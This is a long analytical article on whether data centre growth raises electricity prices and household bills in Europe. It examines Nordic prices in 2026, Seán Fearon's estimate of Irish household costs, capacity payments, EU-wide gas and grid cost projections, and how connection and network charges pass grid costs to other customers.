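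Aurora consulted 14 organisations for the study. Its announcement includes statements from four companies: Drax, which owns a large power station in Yorkshire; Apatura, which develops storage and data centre projects in Scotland; NTR, an asset manager; and Relode, which plans sites for large electricity users. Drax and Apatura argue for projects like their own, and Relode wants large users at the front of the connection queue, so their support is weak evidence that the findings are right.

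Official figures do not provide the missing information. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, said it had not tried to calculate the effect on consumer bills when it advised on the government's plan for clean power by 2030.

### How trade spreads a price rise

Electricity traded between European countries normally flows from a cheaper area to a more expensive one until prices are equal or the line between them is full. If the line still has room, a new data centre raises the price a little in both areas rather than a lot in one. Once the line is full, any further price increase is limited to the area with the new demand.

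Trade therefore limits price rises in the country that hosts the data centres but raises prices somewhat in neighbouring countries. The effect on a neighbour may be visible only as lower imports. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *A winter without snow depletes Europe’s clean energy reservoir* (2026) reports that Norway's exports to the United Kingdom and Germany fell by about 50% and 40%, respectively, in early 2026 after a dry winter. Staffan Bergh of the consultancy Bodecker Partners said that importing countries then often have to use more expensive plants. A large new load in Norway would affect them in the same way.

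Price rises can also come from abroad. Southern Sweden is well connected to the continental grid, so expensive gas in Germany raises its electricity prices, and the lines from northern Sweden can't carry enough cheaper power south to offset this. The Swedish supplier Bixia expected winter prices of 1.80 kronor per kWh in the far south and about 0.70 in the north, according to Dagens PS's *Elpriset upp 67 procent i vinter*. New lines narrow such gaps, lowering prices in the more expensive area and usually raising them in the cheaper one.

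### Prices in 2026

European electricity prices rose sharply in the second half of 2026, mainly because of gas. The average EU wholesale electricity price in 2025 was €85 per MWh, according to the European Commission's *Gas and electricity market reports*. In 2026 the conflict between the United States and Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz and stopped most gas exports from Qatar. The energy company Axpo reports that the European gas price averaged €61.50 per MWh in August and that the EU entered September with its gas stores 65% full, the lowest level in fifteen years. A gas plant burns about two units of gas to make one unit of electricity, so each €10 rise in the gas price per MWh adds about €20 per MWh to the cost of its electricity.

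Electricity prices at first rose far less than gas prices. Between February and August, gas rose by 88.4% and wholesale electricity by 22.8%, according to Eurelectric. Between February and May, electricity fell by 7% while gas rose by 41%. Eurelectric's *Power Barometer 2026* (2026) attributes the difference to a decade of investment in clean power, and contrasts Spain, which has a lot of wind and solar power, with Italy, which relies more on gas and had higher prices. From March, the average electricity price was below the running cost of a gas plant, which means gas plants set the price less often.

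This protection weakened later in the year. Summer heatwaves increased demand and limited nuclear output, and Nordic hydropower produced less. The average European spot price reached €175.37 per MWh in October, 70% higher than in July, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *European electricity prices surge as winter begins* (2026). On 9 November the wind dropped across much of north-western Europe. *Europe Power Prices Shoot Above €600 as Wind Collapses* (Brendel and Wertz, 2026) reports that the German price averaged €345.64 that day and exceeded €600 for some quarter-hours in the evening. Alessandro Armenia, an analyst at the data company Kpler, said that gas alone could not explain such prices and that the system was short of power.

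Extra constant demand raises prices most during a shortage like this one, but the immediate causes of the increase were the weather, gas and reactor maintenance. None of these accounts lists data centres as a cause. The causes are hard to separate even in Ireland, which has many data centres. The wholesale price there rose by more than 56% in the year to July 2026, according to the CSO's *Wholesale electricity prices rose by more than 56%*, but gas had also become much more expensive.

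The prices businesses pay had not yet caught up. According to Eurostat's *Non-household electricity prices fall further in 2026* (2026), non-household customers, such as medium-sized firms using between 500 and 2,000 MWh a year, paid an EU average of €0.18 per kWh in the first half of 2026. This was 5.4% less than a year earlier, and prices fell in 19 EU countries.

Sweden and Finland had the largest increases for these customers, at 18.8% and 18.7%, but still had the two lowest prices in the EU, at €0.12 and €0.09 per kWh. The Brussels Times reports that household prices rose by 18.4% in Finland but fell by 31.7% in Denmark. Developers are building data centres in all three countries, but that does not prove data centres caused the increases in Sweden and Finland.

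### What raised Nordic prices

The Nordic region gets more than half of its electricity from hydropower, so its prices depend heavily on rain and snow. Reservoir owners can save water for later, so when they expect a shortage, they charge more to release it now. This raises the electricity price long before the water runs out.

The winter of 2025–26 was Norway's coldest since 2010 and its driest in decades. By spring the mountain snow held about 25 TWh less energy than normal, nearly a fifth of Norway's hydropower output in 2025. Wind speeds across Scandinavia in January and February were the lowest since 2013, and the cold increased heating demand. Winter prices in northern Sweden rose to more than four times their 2025 level. In early February the daily average price exceeded €300 per MWh in Estonia and was just as high in Finland. Traders attributed these prices to cold weather and weak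 wind, according to ERR's *Cold weather driving up price of electricity*.

Norway's energy regulator gave the same reasons in June, when prices in southern Norway had averaged more than €100 per MWh so far that year, about double those of 2025. Sweden also had one large reactor shut down and another at half power, according to Sofokleous10's *Νορβηγία και Σουηδία αναμένουν αυξημένες τιμές ενέργειας το καλοκαίρι* (2026). Nordic reservoirs were 38.6% full in late May, against a normal 45.3%, according to Energimarknadsinspektionen's *Läget på elmarknaden vecka 22 2026* (2026). Finnish prices in the first months of the year were 76% higher than a year earlier. The trading company Mind Energy blamed low water levels and expensive gas, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Ennuste* (2026).

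Data centres are too small to explain increases of this size. The Norwegian transmission operator Statnett puts their consumption across the region at 8 TWh in 2024 and forecasts 28 TWh in 2030, an average increase of just over 3 TWh a year. The shortage of snow in Norway alone was more than seven times that annual increase. When the wind weakened and Finland's largest reactor shut down for several days in late November, prices rose again, to their highest since December 2022, according to UA.News' *Sweden electricity prices to hit highest level since 2022*.

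### The Nordic power balance to 2030

Statnett expects data centres' share of Nordic demand to rise from 2% in 2024 to 5% in 2030, when they would use 9 TWh in Sweden, 8 in Denmark, 7 in Norway and 4 in Finland. Norwegian consumption could be higher, because grid companies there have reserved 3.5 GW for data centres and another 5.4 GW is waiting. At a load factor of 0.5, data centres would use about 15 TWh a year from the reserved capacity alone, though Norway's government expects that companies will not build all of it.

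The Nordic electricity surplus is likely to shrink over a similar period. *Aktuella tendenser i kraftsystemet* (2026), a study by the Swedish transmission operator Svenska kraftnät, simulates each year from 2026 to 2030 using the weather of 35 past years. On average the surplus falls from 53 to 29 TWh, and in some weather years it becomes a deficit. Svenska kraftnät stresses that this is a planning scenario with deliberately high demand, not a forecast.

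The 20 TWh of data centre growth and the 24 TWh fall in the surplus come from different studies and cover different years, so their similar size does not show that one explains the other. In the Swedish scenario, Nordic demand grows by about 101 TWh and production by about 77 TWh. Data centres would account for at most a fifth of the new demand. If data centres did not grow and companies still built the same plants, most of the surplus would remain. The same would be true if Swedish industry and hydrogen production did not grow, since together they add 27 TWh.

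The breakdown for Sweden is clearer because it comes from a single study:

| Swedish electricity use | 2026 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Increase (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 48 | 62 | 14 |
| Hydrogen production | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Data centres | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Transport | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| All uses, including homes and services | 137 | 177 | 40 |

Sweden's surplus falls from 34 to 12 TWh in this scenario. With the same supply but no data centre growth, it would still fall to about 18 TWh. Hydrogen is the least certain of the large increases because companies have already postponed many projects, whereas Svenska kraftnät has added data centre projects since its previous study. Data centres could therefore account for a larger share of the actual growth than the table suggests, while total growth could be smaller.

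The scenario includes no new Swedish hydropower, nuclear power or offshore wind before 2030. Almost all the growth in supply comes from onshore wind and solar power, which do not produce steadily enough to match a constant load. Norway's supply also tightens, with NVE expecting an annual surplus of only 4 TWh in 2030 and a margin of 1.2 GW at peak demand.

Argus expects a tighter balance to support higher prices across the region. In the Swedish scenario, the effect is strongest in the far north, where power has long been cheap. A surplus of 14 TWh there becomes a deficit of 1 TWh, and the share of hours with prices above €100 per MWh rises from 1% to 10%. In the far south, the share rises from 8% to 14%. As the surplus shrinks, continental prices, which often depend on gas, set the Nordic price in more hours.

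The scenario may understate future prices. It uses a gas price of €32.60 per MWh for 2026 and lower prices for later years, but the actual price in August 2026 was almost twice as high. It also treats prices in Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and Britain as fixed, so it leaves out any increase there caused by lower Nordic exports. However, it assumes high demand, so it may overstate the fall in the surplus.

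Norway's energy ministry still expects Nordic electricity to remain cheaper than electricity in northern Europe, but it expects higher prices to reduce demand from heavy industry and other sectors. If factories use less power because data centres have made it more expensive, the wholesale price will rise less than it otherwise would, but industrial production will fall.

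## Estimates of the cost in Ireland and across the EU

If data centres raise other customers' bills, the effect should be easiest to find in Ireland. Data centres there used 1.24 TWh in 2015 and 7.66 TWh in 2025, and their share of metered electricity rose from 5% to 23%, according to official figures in FactCheckNI's *Energy on this island* (2026). All other customers used 8.4% more over the decade, so data centres account for about three quarters of the country's growth in demand. Data centre consumption grew by 518%. Some outlets reported 360%, which is the growth in data centres' share of metered electricity.

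### How Fearon simulated a market without data centres

Seán Fearon's *The Cost of Data Centres* (May 2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate the cost of this growth. Fearon is an ecological economist at the Autonomous University of Barcelona. Friends of the Earth Ireland and Beyond Fossil Fuels, which both campaign for a halt to new data centres, commissioned the study.

Fearon used hourly data from 2015 to 2023, combining records from EirGrid, the Irish transmission operator, with wholesale prices published by ENTSO-E. The method, residual demand modelling, uses past data to estimate how the price rises with residual demand, which is the demand left after wind and solar farms have supplied what they can. In Ireland, gas plants meet most of it. Fearon then compared the actual market with a hypothetical one in which the island had no data centres.

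Suppose that in one hour Irish customers use 5 GW and wind farms supply 2 GW, leaving a residual demand of 3 GW. Without 0.7 GW of data centres, residual demand would be 2.3 GW. If electricity typically costs €120 per MWh when residual demand is 3 GW and €105 when it is 2.3 GW, data centres have added €15 per MWh in that hour, and a home that uses 1 kWh pays 1.5 cents more. The household total is the sum of these hourly extra costs over nine years.

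Fearon describes data centres' constant demand as a "rising floor" under the evening peak, when households all use power at once and gas is already likely to set the price.

### What households paid

Fearon estimates that data centres added €715 million to households' electricity bills between 2015 and 2023, or €360 for the average household. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Data centres have drained €715 million from the Irish economy* (2026) puts the added cost at about 8.5% of the average bill at the height of the 2022 energy crisis. The group says elsewhere that households paid 8.5% more that year, but a cost that makes up 8.5% of a bill raises it by 9.3%. The poorest households paid an extra €209 between 2021 and 2023.

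Rosi Leonard, who leads the Irish group's data centre campaign, gave a lower average in *Ireland's data centre energy drain*, an article on the news site The Journal. It puts the cost for 2015 to 2023 at €715 million, or €263 per household. Dividing the total by €360 gives about 2 million households, close to the number of homes with an electricity account. Dividing it by €263 gives 2.7 million, more than all the electricity meters in the country, including those of businesses. The left-wing party People Before Profit, in *Conor Reddy Slams 'Data Centre Levy' on Soaring Household Electricity Costs*, gives €263 as the average for 2021 to 2023 alone. Leonard's article most likely uses this three-year figure for the whole nine-year period.

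If so, almost three quarters of the nine-year cost came in the three years when gas was most expensive. The average household paid about €88 a year in that period, compared with €16 a year in the six years before. For a home using 4,000 kWh a year, that is 2.2 cents per kWh, up from 0.4 cents. Data centres also used more electricity by then, but their consumption did not grow nearly enough to explain a fivefold increase in cost.

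The claim that data centres "drained" €715 million from the Irish economy goes further than the study supports. Much of the extra money goes to the owners of plants that are cheaper to run, and some of those owners are Irish, including the mostly state-owned utility ESB. Households lose that money, but a transfer from them to Irish power companies is not a loss to the whole economy. The part that pays for imported gas does leave the country.

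The €715 million estimate covers only households. Shops, farms and factories buy from the same wholesale market, which also serves Northern Ireland. If the model is right, the total cost to everyone other than data centres would be considerably higher.

### The projections to 2034

To estimate costs for 2025 to 2034, Fearon combined EirGrid's low, medium and high forecasts of data centre demand with projections of renewable generation. The table shows the results alongside the past costs. The first row is the €360 minus €263.

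| Period and scenario | Extra cost per household | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | €97 | €16 |
| 2021–2023 | €263 | €88 |
| 2025–2034, low data centre demand | €295 | €30 |
| 2025–2034, medium | €461 | €46 |
| 2025–2034, high | €644 | €64 |

The Irish Examiner's *Report warns of higher energy costs in the next decade* puts the future cost across all households at €633 million to €1.43 billion. Friends of the Earth Ireland often quotes only the top of this range, saying for example that households are "set to face" €1.43 billion. The headline on Leonard's article is less accurate, since it says large technology companies have already added €1.4 billion to bills.

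Even in the high scenario, data centres would cost households less per year than they did from 2021 to 2023, despite using far more electricity. The price of gas affects this cost at least as much as the number of data centres does. Beyond Fossil Fuels estimates that the average annual Irish electricity bill rose from €1,112 in 2020 to €1,729 in 2026. The €64 cost is about a tenth of that rise.

Fearon based future hourly prices on historical patterns, according to a note to Beyond Fossil Fuels' *As Europe bets on AI and data centres, Ireland shows the risk* (2026). This is a strong assumption for a ten-year projection. More batteries and the cable now under construction between Ireland and France would make prices rise less steeply when residual demand is high. Higher gas prices or delays in building wind farms would make them rise more steeply.

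Fearon simulated a new energy crisis by applying the wholesale price conditions of 2022 to the scenarios. This raises the highest total by about 12%, to €1.6 billion, which is a surprisingly small increase given how much of the past cost fell in the crisis years. Either the simulated crisis is short, or the historical patterns behind the ordinary scenarios already include some of the high prices of recent years. In the second case, the ordinary scenarios would overstate the cost in a decade of cheap gas.

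Fearon also found that limiting data centre demand and building renewables faster could save the average household €435 over the decade, even with another crisis. Building renewables faster does not remove the effect on its own in most scenarios, because data centre demand grows too quickly. Leonard writes that a cost of about €200 per household would remain even in the most favourable case.

### Would Ireland have had the same power plants?

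As Fearon and the two campaign groups describe it, the simulated market differs from the real one only in its demand. Over nine years, though, power companies selling several terawatt-hours less would have built fewer wind farms and gas plants, or closed old ones earlier. Prices would then have been higher than in the model, so the €715 million estimate is too high to that extent.

The available evidence suggests that this correction is fairly small for wind. The Electricity Association of Ireland's *Data Centres in Ireland's Evolving Energy Landscape* (2026) reports that power purchase agreements with companies financed about half of the wind capacity developed in Ireland between 2020 and 2023. Those wind farms produced only enough to meet about 16% of the demand that data centres added in the same period. Even if none of them would exist without data centres, other plants still had to meet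 more than four fifths of the new demand.

Data centres' share of electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 21% in 2023, and few power plants can be planned and built in two years. Holding the plants fixed is therefore a reasonable approximation for the years in which most of the estimated cost arose. It is less accurate for the slower growth before 2021, and less accurate still for the projections, because investors have time to respond over a decade.

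FactCheckNI asked Northern Ireland's energy regulator whether data centres in the Republic of Ireland had raised prices in the north. The regulator replied that extra demand can push wholesale prices up or down, that prices might fall if more renewable electricity is used, and that the effect of any single factor is difficult to isolate. Fearon's method partly addresses this objection, since removing data centres on a very windy night changes the modelled price little. However, it cannot show whether a steady buyer for that wind power would have encouraged more wind farms.

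### The costs that data centres share

Fearon's figure is an estimate of wholesale costs, according to *The Cost of Data Centres* (2026), a summary by CUSP, the research centre where Fearon is a fellow. It therefore leaves out the other ways large customers affect bills, including those that lower them. The Electricity Association of Ireland stresses the effects that lower bills, arguing that large users widen the base over which the power system can recover its fixed costs. The association's members own 90% of the market's generation and retail business, so they sell more when data centres grow and earn more when prices rise.

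One of those costs is the Public Service Obligation levy, which supports renewable power. The association calculates that a 100 MW site pays about €70,000 a month, or €840,000 a year. If Irish data centres use an average of 60% of their connection capacity, they need about 1.5 GW of connections and together pay roughly €12 million a year. This offsets only a small part of Fearon's estimate, which averages €79 million a year over the whole period and about €174 million a year from 2021 to 2023.

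Network charges are much larger and could change the result. At their 2025 consumption, data centres would have to pay about €10 per MWh more than the grid costs they cause to save other customers €79 million a year. Whether they pay that much extra is disputed. Fergal Mulligan, who chairs the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told a parliamentary committee in May that data centres pay their fair share of network charges, according to the Irish Examiner's *Customer energy bills are not bearing a 'disproportionate brunt' from data centres*. His statement does not contradict Fearon's estimate, because a data centre can pay its fair share of grid costs and still raise the price of electricity.

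But ESRI (2025), Ireland's main economic research institute, told the same parliament that Irish tariffs do not currently reflect costs, and the CRU is reviewing them. In *Households forced to pay more to subsidise energy bills for big companies*, Lynn Boylan, a member of the European Parliament and a critic of the regulator's latest price decision, cites the regulator's own analysis of it. Household network charges are to rise by 15% to 28%, while those of the largest users, such as data centres, are to fall by 6% to 20%. These percentages do not show which group was overpaying before, but lower charges do mean that data centres contribute less towards the fixed costs they share with households.

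Wind and solar farms provide a second offset. Under support schemes introduced in Ireland since 2019, they pay money back to consumers when market prices are high. ESRI's *Irish electricity prices reflect several key trends* reports that these rebates gave each household a credit of €89 in 2022/23. If data centres pushed up the wholesale price, they also increased the rebates. Only that increase should be subtracted from Fearon's estimate, and it would be a fraction of the €89 because high gas prices accounted for most of the credit.

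The government's reply concerns jobs and tax revenue rather than electricity costs. In RTÉ's *Data centres may be leading to higher energy costs for households*, the deputy prime minister, Simon Harris, warns against making data centres "the bogeyman" and points to the six sectors that depend on them most. Data centre capacity in Ireland is said to have enabled 875,000 jobs in those sectors and €14.6 billion a year in employment taxes. If 1% of that tax revenue would disappear without Irish data centres, the loss would exceed Fearon's annual estimate.

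The word "enabled" is a problem because banks and software firms could use data centres in other countries for at least some of their work, so not all of their jobs depend on having data centres in Ireland. Leonard notes that fewer than 1% of Irish workers have jobs in a data centre. A benefit to the public finances also does not help people with their electricity bills unless the government uses it for that purpose.

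Data centres very likely raised wholesale electricity prices in Ireland, particularly during the crisis, because the country depends on gas and data centres grew quickly. Fearon's estimate of the size of the effect is less certain. The net cost per household after levies, network charges and rebates could be well below €360. Fearon does not claim precision and describes all the results as estimates that reveal trends.

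### Irish capacity payments

Fearon's estimate leaves out Ireland's capacity payments to backup plants and batteries, so any of these payments that data centres cause come on top of the €715 million. Beyond Fossil Fuels' March briefing, *Ireland's capacity market renewal* (2026), puts the cost of capacity contracts at over €7 billion between 2018 and 2037, with more than two thirds going to gas plants. Irish auction prices have reached €147,580 per MW a year, the highest in Europe, and ACER has warned that the country pays ten times as much as some others.

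The €7 billion is the cost of the entire system, and the briefing does not estimate how much of it data centres cause. It calls on the CRU to work that out and to charge data centres for it. A rough estimate can start from the 0.87 GW that Irish data centres drew on average in 2025. Buying that much capacity at the highest auction price would cost €129 million a year. This overstates what data centres have added so far, because older contracts are much cheaper and keep the average cost of the whole system to about €350 million a year. The figure is a better guide to what another 0.87 GW of demand would cost at recent prices, before counting what the data centres themselves would pay.

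Leaving out capacity payments makes Fearon's estimate too low, while holding the set of power plants fixed makes it too high. The two errors are connected because companies would have kept fewer plants running in an Ireland without data centres. Hourly prices would then have been higher than modelled, but customers would have paid for less capacity.

Beyond Fossil Fuels argues that EU rules already require the customers who create the need for capacity to contribute more. Ireland's capacity scheme needs new approval from the European Commission in 2028, and under the EU's current model for such schemes, customers pay at least 90% of the cost according to how much they use in the most expensive 1% to 5% of hours. This might help data centres more than the group expects, because their demand is nearly constant while everyone else uses more on winter evenings. If total demand in the expensive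 hours is one and a half times its average, data centres' share of demand falls from 23% to about 15%, and so does their share of the cost. They would pay more if charged by total annual consumption.

Data centres can also earn money from the scheme by promising to cut their use of grid power when EirGrid tells them to. These contracts make up over 6% of the capacity Ireland has bought, although not all of them are with data centres. Some sites would probably meet the promise by switching on their own fossil-fuel generators. The group objects that a bigger data centre with bigger generators earns more. This is a reasonable objection on emissions, but a site that does stop using grid power at peak demand saves other customers from paying for a power plant to serve it. Irish rules now partly settle the question for new sites by requiring large data centres to supply generation or storage to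 match their own demand.

### From Ireland to the EU

Ireland's experience does not transfer directly to the rest of Europe. Data centres use around 3% of the continent's electricity, many countries rely much less on gas than Ireland does, and most have more grid connections to their neighbours. *Big Tech/Big Threat*, a December 2026 report by Beyond Fossil Fuels, estimates that if the EU triples its data centre capacity, the extra costs between 2027 and 2032 could reach €28.8 billion for electricity grids and €44.76 billion for gas. Diário de Notícias' *Expansão dos centros de dados na UE pode afetar segurança energética* gives the total as €73.6 billion.

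The gas figure assumes that gas plants meet half of the new demand. By 2032 data centres would use 239 TWh a year more than they do now. ABC Color reports the totals without the steps between them, but they can be reconstructed. If the demand builds up evenly, it is one sixth of 239 TWh in 2027, two sixths in 2028 and so on, until it reaches the full amount in 2032:

239 TWh × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) ÷ 6 ≈ 836 TWh

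Half of this is 418 TWh of electricity from gas. Dividing €44.76 billion by 418 TWh gives about €107 of fuel per MWh.

The group's emissions figure supports this reconstruction. The group expects the gas plants to cause almost 205 million tonnes of emissions, which works out at 490 kg per MWh. The UN's climate panel has used the same value for efficient gas plants, including the emissions from producing and transporting the gas.

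The report's cost estimate implies a high gas price. It projects that the EU will import an additional 32.9 billion cubic metres of gas by pipeline and 27.3 million tonnes by ship. Together these hold roughly 740 TWh of energy, which puts the implied price at about €60 per MWh. That is close to the European average in August 2026, so the estimate in effect applies a crisis price for six years.

The German think tank Agora Energiewende calculated a somewhat lower cost. It found that if European data centres shifted about a fifth of their demand to times of abundant clean power, they would avoid 20 TWh of fossil generation and save consumers €1.7 billion a year, mostly on gas. That is €85 per MWh avoided.

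The estimate depends even more on the assumed current electricity use than on the price. Beyond Fossil Fuels starts from 119 TWh, while the European Commission's figure for 2024 is 70 TWh. Most forecasters also expect capacity to double by 2030 rather than triple. The table shows how the gas bill changes with these assumptions if gas still meets half the new demand. The last row uses the gas price of €32.60 that Svenska kraftnät assumed for 2026 before the crisis.

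| Current use | Growth by 2032 | Gas price per MWh | Spending on gas, 2027–2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 TWh | Triples | €60 | €45 billion |
| 70 TWh | Triples | €60 | €26 billion |
| 70 TWh | Doubles | €60 | €13 billion |
| 70 TWh | Doubles | €33 | €7 billion |

Gas plants might also meet more or less than half of the new demand. The group considered a case in which new data centres run only on renewable power. Capital reports that these centres would then take about 44% of the additional wind and solar output Europe expects in 2032. Factories and electric vehicles would have to compete for the rest, so some of the pressure on prices would remain.

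### Why spending on gas is not a rise in bills

The headline of Capital's article says that bills could rise by €73 billion, but the text says more cautiously that the costs risk reaching consumers through their bills. Most of the cost of the gas should not reach other customers' bills, because data centres pay for their own electricity. When a gas plant burns €107 of fuel to supply a data centre with one MWh, the price the data centre pays has to cover that fuel, or the plant would not run.

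Other customers pay more for the electricity they already use if the additional demand raises its price. This extra cost can be smaller or larger than the fuel bill. The EU uses roughly 2,500 TWh a year, so an average rise of €1 per MWh costs customers €2.5 billion a year, or €15 billion over six years. A rise of €3 per MWh would cost them about €45 billion, close to the estimate's €44.76 billion for gas. If investors built enough new plants to keep the price unchanged, other customers would pay nothing extra, even with the same spending on gas.

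Fearon's study of Ireland estimates the effect on household bills by multiplying the change in price by the amount of electricity households use. *Big Tech/Big Threat* measures how much fuel the EU would have to buy. That figure is relevant to Europe's dependence on imports, since 61% of the additional shipped gas would come from the United States, but it isn't the amount that would be added to household bills.

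Other customers are more likely to bear the €28.8 billion cost for grids. It averages €4.8 billion a year, or about €1.90 per MWh (0.19 cents per kWh) if spread over all EU consumption. A household using 2,900 kWh a year would pay between €5 and €6 of it annually. The IEA cites an ACER estimate that congestion on the EU's grids cost €4.3 billion in 2024. Grid companies would notice an additional cost of similar size, but it would add less than 1% to the average household bill.

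The yearly amount on bills would probably start lower, because grid companies recover the cost of a new line over several decades, with interest. Data centres would also pay part of the sum. If they paid all of it within the six years through a charge on their new consumption, that charge would be about €34 per MWh.

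## How the cost of new grid reaches other customers

When a grid company builds a substation for a data centre, the data centre pays part of the cost upfront through a connection charge. The company finances the rest and recovers it over decades from everyone who uses the grid, including the data centre. Whether other customers pay more depends on how much the new grid costs and how much of that the data centre pays over the years.

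### What a connection charge covers

A connection charge is usually a single payment. A shallow charge covers only the new customer's own link, meaning the cable and equipment that join it to the existing grid. A deep charge also covers reinforcement, the work that lets the wider grid carry the extra power. If a data centre needs a €20 million link and €80 million of reinforcement, it pays €20 million under a shallow charge and €100 million under a deep one. Under the shallow charge, all customers cover the other €80 million through their network charges.

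ACER's *Getting the signals right* (2025) found that 10 of 28 European countries use only shallow charges, 5 use only deep ones, and 13 use both, depending on the customer or the part of the grid. Some countries charge power plants for reinforcement but do not charge consumers, which include data centres. TechRadar reports Moody's view that the grid company usually pays for wider reinforcement. This fairly describes much of Europe, but not all of it.

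In Germany, transmission operators use both shallow and deep charges, and local grids have no specific rules for connection charges. A French customer pays one charge to the company whose grid it joins, and that company must pass on the part that covers work on other companies' grids. A data centre on a local line can therefore pay for work on the high-voltage grid. Denmark planned to introduce connection fees in 2025 that vary by area for large consumers, defined as those connected at more than 10,000 volts. The Dutch transmission operator charges the actual cost of each connection and bases its yearly charges on capacity rather than electricity used.

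Deep charges encourage developers to build where the grid is strong and discourage applicants who have no firm plan. But they are harder to calculate and less predictable than shallow charges, and the first customer in an area may pay for a line that later customers use cheaply. About half the countries address this with refunds or cost sharing.

ACER recommends considering deep charges with cost sharing where location matters, but adds that connection charges may have little influence on where companies build. That is probably true of data centres, because €80 million of reinforcement adds only 2% to the cost of a €4 billion project, while a faster connection elsewhere could be worth much more. A deep charge would still keep the €80 million off other customers' bills.

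### From a substation to a bill

Any cost that the connection charge leaves over enters the company's allowed revenue, the total it may collect from customers in a year. According to ACER's *Managing the ramp-up of electricity distribution investments to better serve grid users* (2026), setting network charges takes three steps. The national regulator determines the allowed revenue, chooses the structure of the charges and then divides the revenue among them. In simplified form, the first step is:

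allowed revenue = asset value × permitted return + depreciation + running costs

The asset value is the investment that the company has not yet recovered. The permitted return on it pays lenders and shareholders, and depreciation repays the investment in yearly instalments. The *Report on Regulatory Frameworks for European Energy Networks 2025* (2026) from CEER, the council of Europe's national energy regulators, treats all three as key parameters for investors. Countries calculate each of them differently.

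Take a substation that costs €100 million, lasts 40 years, earns a 6% return and needs €1 million a year to run. In its first year it adds this much to allowed revenue:

€100 million × 6% + €2.5 million + €1 million = €9.5 million

After 20 years half the investment is repaid, so the return is €3 million and the yearly total is €6.5 million. Over the full 40 years customers pay about €263 million, of which €123 million is return. If a connection charge covered the substation at the start, they would pay only the running costs.

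The formula can also encourage too much building. In several countries a grid company earns a return on what it builds, while the regulator presses it to hold down running costs, so it may prefer building a new line even when making better use of an existing one would be cheaper. If it builds a new line to connect a data centre for this reason, other customers help pay for a line that they did not need and that the data centre may not have needed either.

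### How customers share the total

Regulators mainly use two kinds of network charge. One depends on how much electricity a customer uses, in euros per MWh. The other depends on power, measured as either the customer's contracted capacity or its measured peak, and is set in euros per MW. Some countries add a fixed yearly fee.

On average, energy-based charges bring in 54% of transmission revenue and power-based charges 46%. In distribution, the shares are 60% and 33%, and fixed fees bring in the other 7%. These shares vary widely by country. Finland and Denmark recovered their transmission costs from consumers almost entirely through energy-based charges, whereas the Dutch transmission charge does not depend on energy use.

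Customers who are not directly connected to the high-voltage grid pay most of its cost. Local grid companies pay the transmission operator and add the cost to their own charges, so up to 90% of transmission costs reach homes and businesses on the local grids. Only six countries vary these charges by where in a company's area a customer lives, so the cost of reinforcing the grid around a data centre hub spreads to households far from the hub.

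A large data centre that connects directly to the high-voltage grid normally pays nothing towards the local grids, because it does not use them. Its payments can therefore lower other customers' transmission charges, but not their distribution charges, which are due to cover about two thirds of Europe's future grid investment.

### When a new user lowers the charge and when it raises it

For example, if a grid operator delivers 50 TWh a year and collects €1,000 million entirely through a charge on energy used, the charge is €20 per MWh. The €1,000 million could consist of €420 million in returns (6% on assets worth €7 billion), €280 million of depreciation and €300 million of running costs.

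Data centres then add 5 TWh of demand. The table shows how the charge changes with different amounts of new grid cost, and the effect on a household that uses 2,900 kWh a year. The last two rows cover cases where the company builds the grid but some or all of the demand never arrives.

| New grid cost per year | New demand | Charge per MWh | Effect on the household per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 TWh | €18.2 | €5.30 less |
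| €50 million | 5 TWh | €19.1 | €2.60 less |
| €100 million | 5 TWh | €20.0 | No change |
| €200 million | 5 TWh | €21.8 | €5.30 more |
| €100 million | 2.5 TWh | €20.95 | €2.80 more |
| €100 million | None | €22.0 | €5.80 more |

At the old charge of €20 per MWh, the data centres would pay €100 million a year for their 5 TWh. If they add less than that to annual grid costs, the remainder helps pay for the existing grid. If they add more, existing customers pay the difference. On the same terms as the substation, €100 million a year pays for about €1.05 billion of new grid, or roughly €1.8 million for each MW that the data centres draw on average.

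A data centre on the site of an old power station may need almost no new grid, so its neighbours' charges fall, while one that needs a new line into a crowded city can raise them. American studies that find falling bills and campaigners who predict rising ones can therefore both be right, because they may be looking at grids with different amounts of spare capacity.

The break-even point also depends on how the regulator divides the total. If existing customers draw 5.7 GW on average and 9.5 GW at their peak, and the company charges by peak demand, the €1,000 million works out at about €105 million per GW. The data centres draw a constant 0.57 GW, so they pay €60 million at the old rate, and the break-even point falls from €100 million to €60 million. New grid costing €80 million a year would lower other customers' charges if the company charged by energy and raise them if it charged by peak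 demand.

The lower payment is not necessarily a subsidy, because grid companies size their lines for the busiest hours and a steady user takes up less capacity per MWh than a household that uses most of its power in the evening. ACER favours power-based charges for this reason, and 11 countries have been moving towards them in distribution and four in transmission. This shift will tend to reduce what data centres pay for the same consumption.

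Charging by contracted capacity can make data centres pay more, because they tend to contract for more than they need. *From Gridlock to Grid Asset* (Le Goff, Inderwildi and colleagues, 2025) finds that they routinely reserve 30–40% more capacity than they use. If the data centres in the example contracted for twice their average draw, they would pay about €120 million at the old rate, even more than under an energy charge. Spare capacity that a data centre pays for does not harm other customers financially, although it may keep another applicant waiting.

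The yearly cost of new grid declines as the asset loses value. New grid that costs €130 million in its first year starts above the €100 million break-even but falls below that level after about 15 years. Other customers therefore pay more at first and less later, provided the data centres still use as much power.

### Why grid companies wait for their money

A grid company pays its builders and lenders while a line is under construction, but under many national systems it cannot collect the full cost from customers until later. LNG Journal reports that many operators recover their investment over 20 to 50 years. On the same terms as the substation, a company that has spent €1 billion collects only €95 million in the first full year, so when it doubles its spending, its debt grows much faster than its income. Moody's described this delay in October as a short-term strain on grid companies.

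The European rating agency Scope Ratings reports in *European utilities’ credit outlook is balanced despite accelerating grid capex* (2026) that the grid companies it covers are to invest €45 billion a year, four times as much as in 2020–21. Their debt averaged about five times their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation in 2020–24, and the agency expects it to reach about six times in 2026–27. Those earnings used to be more than ten times their interest payments and will soon be about seven times.

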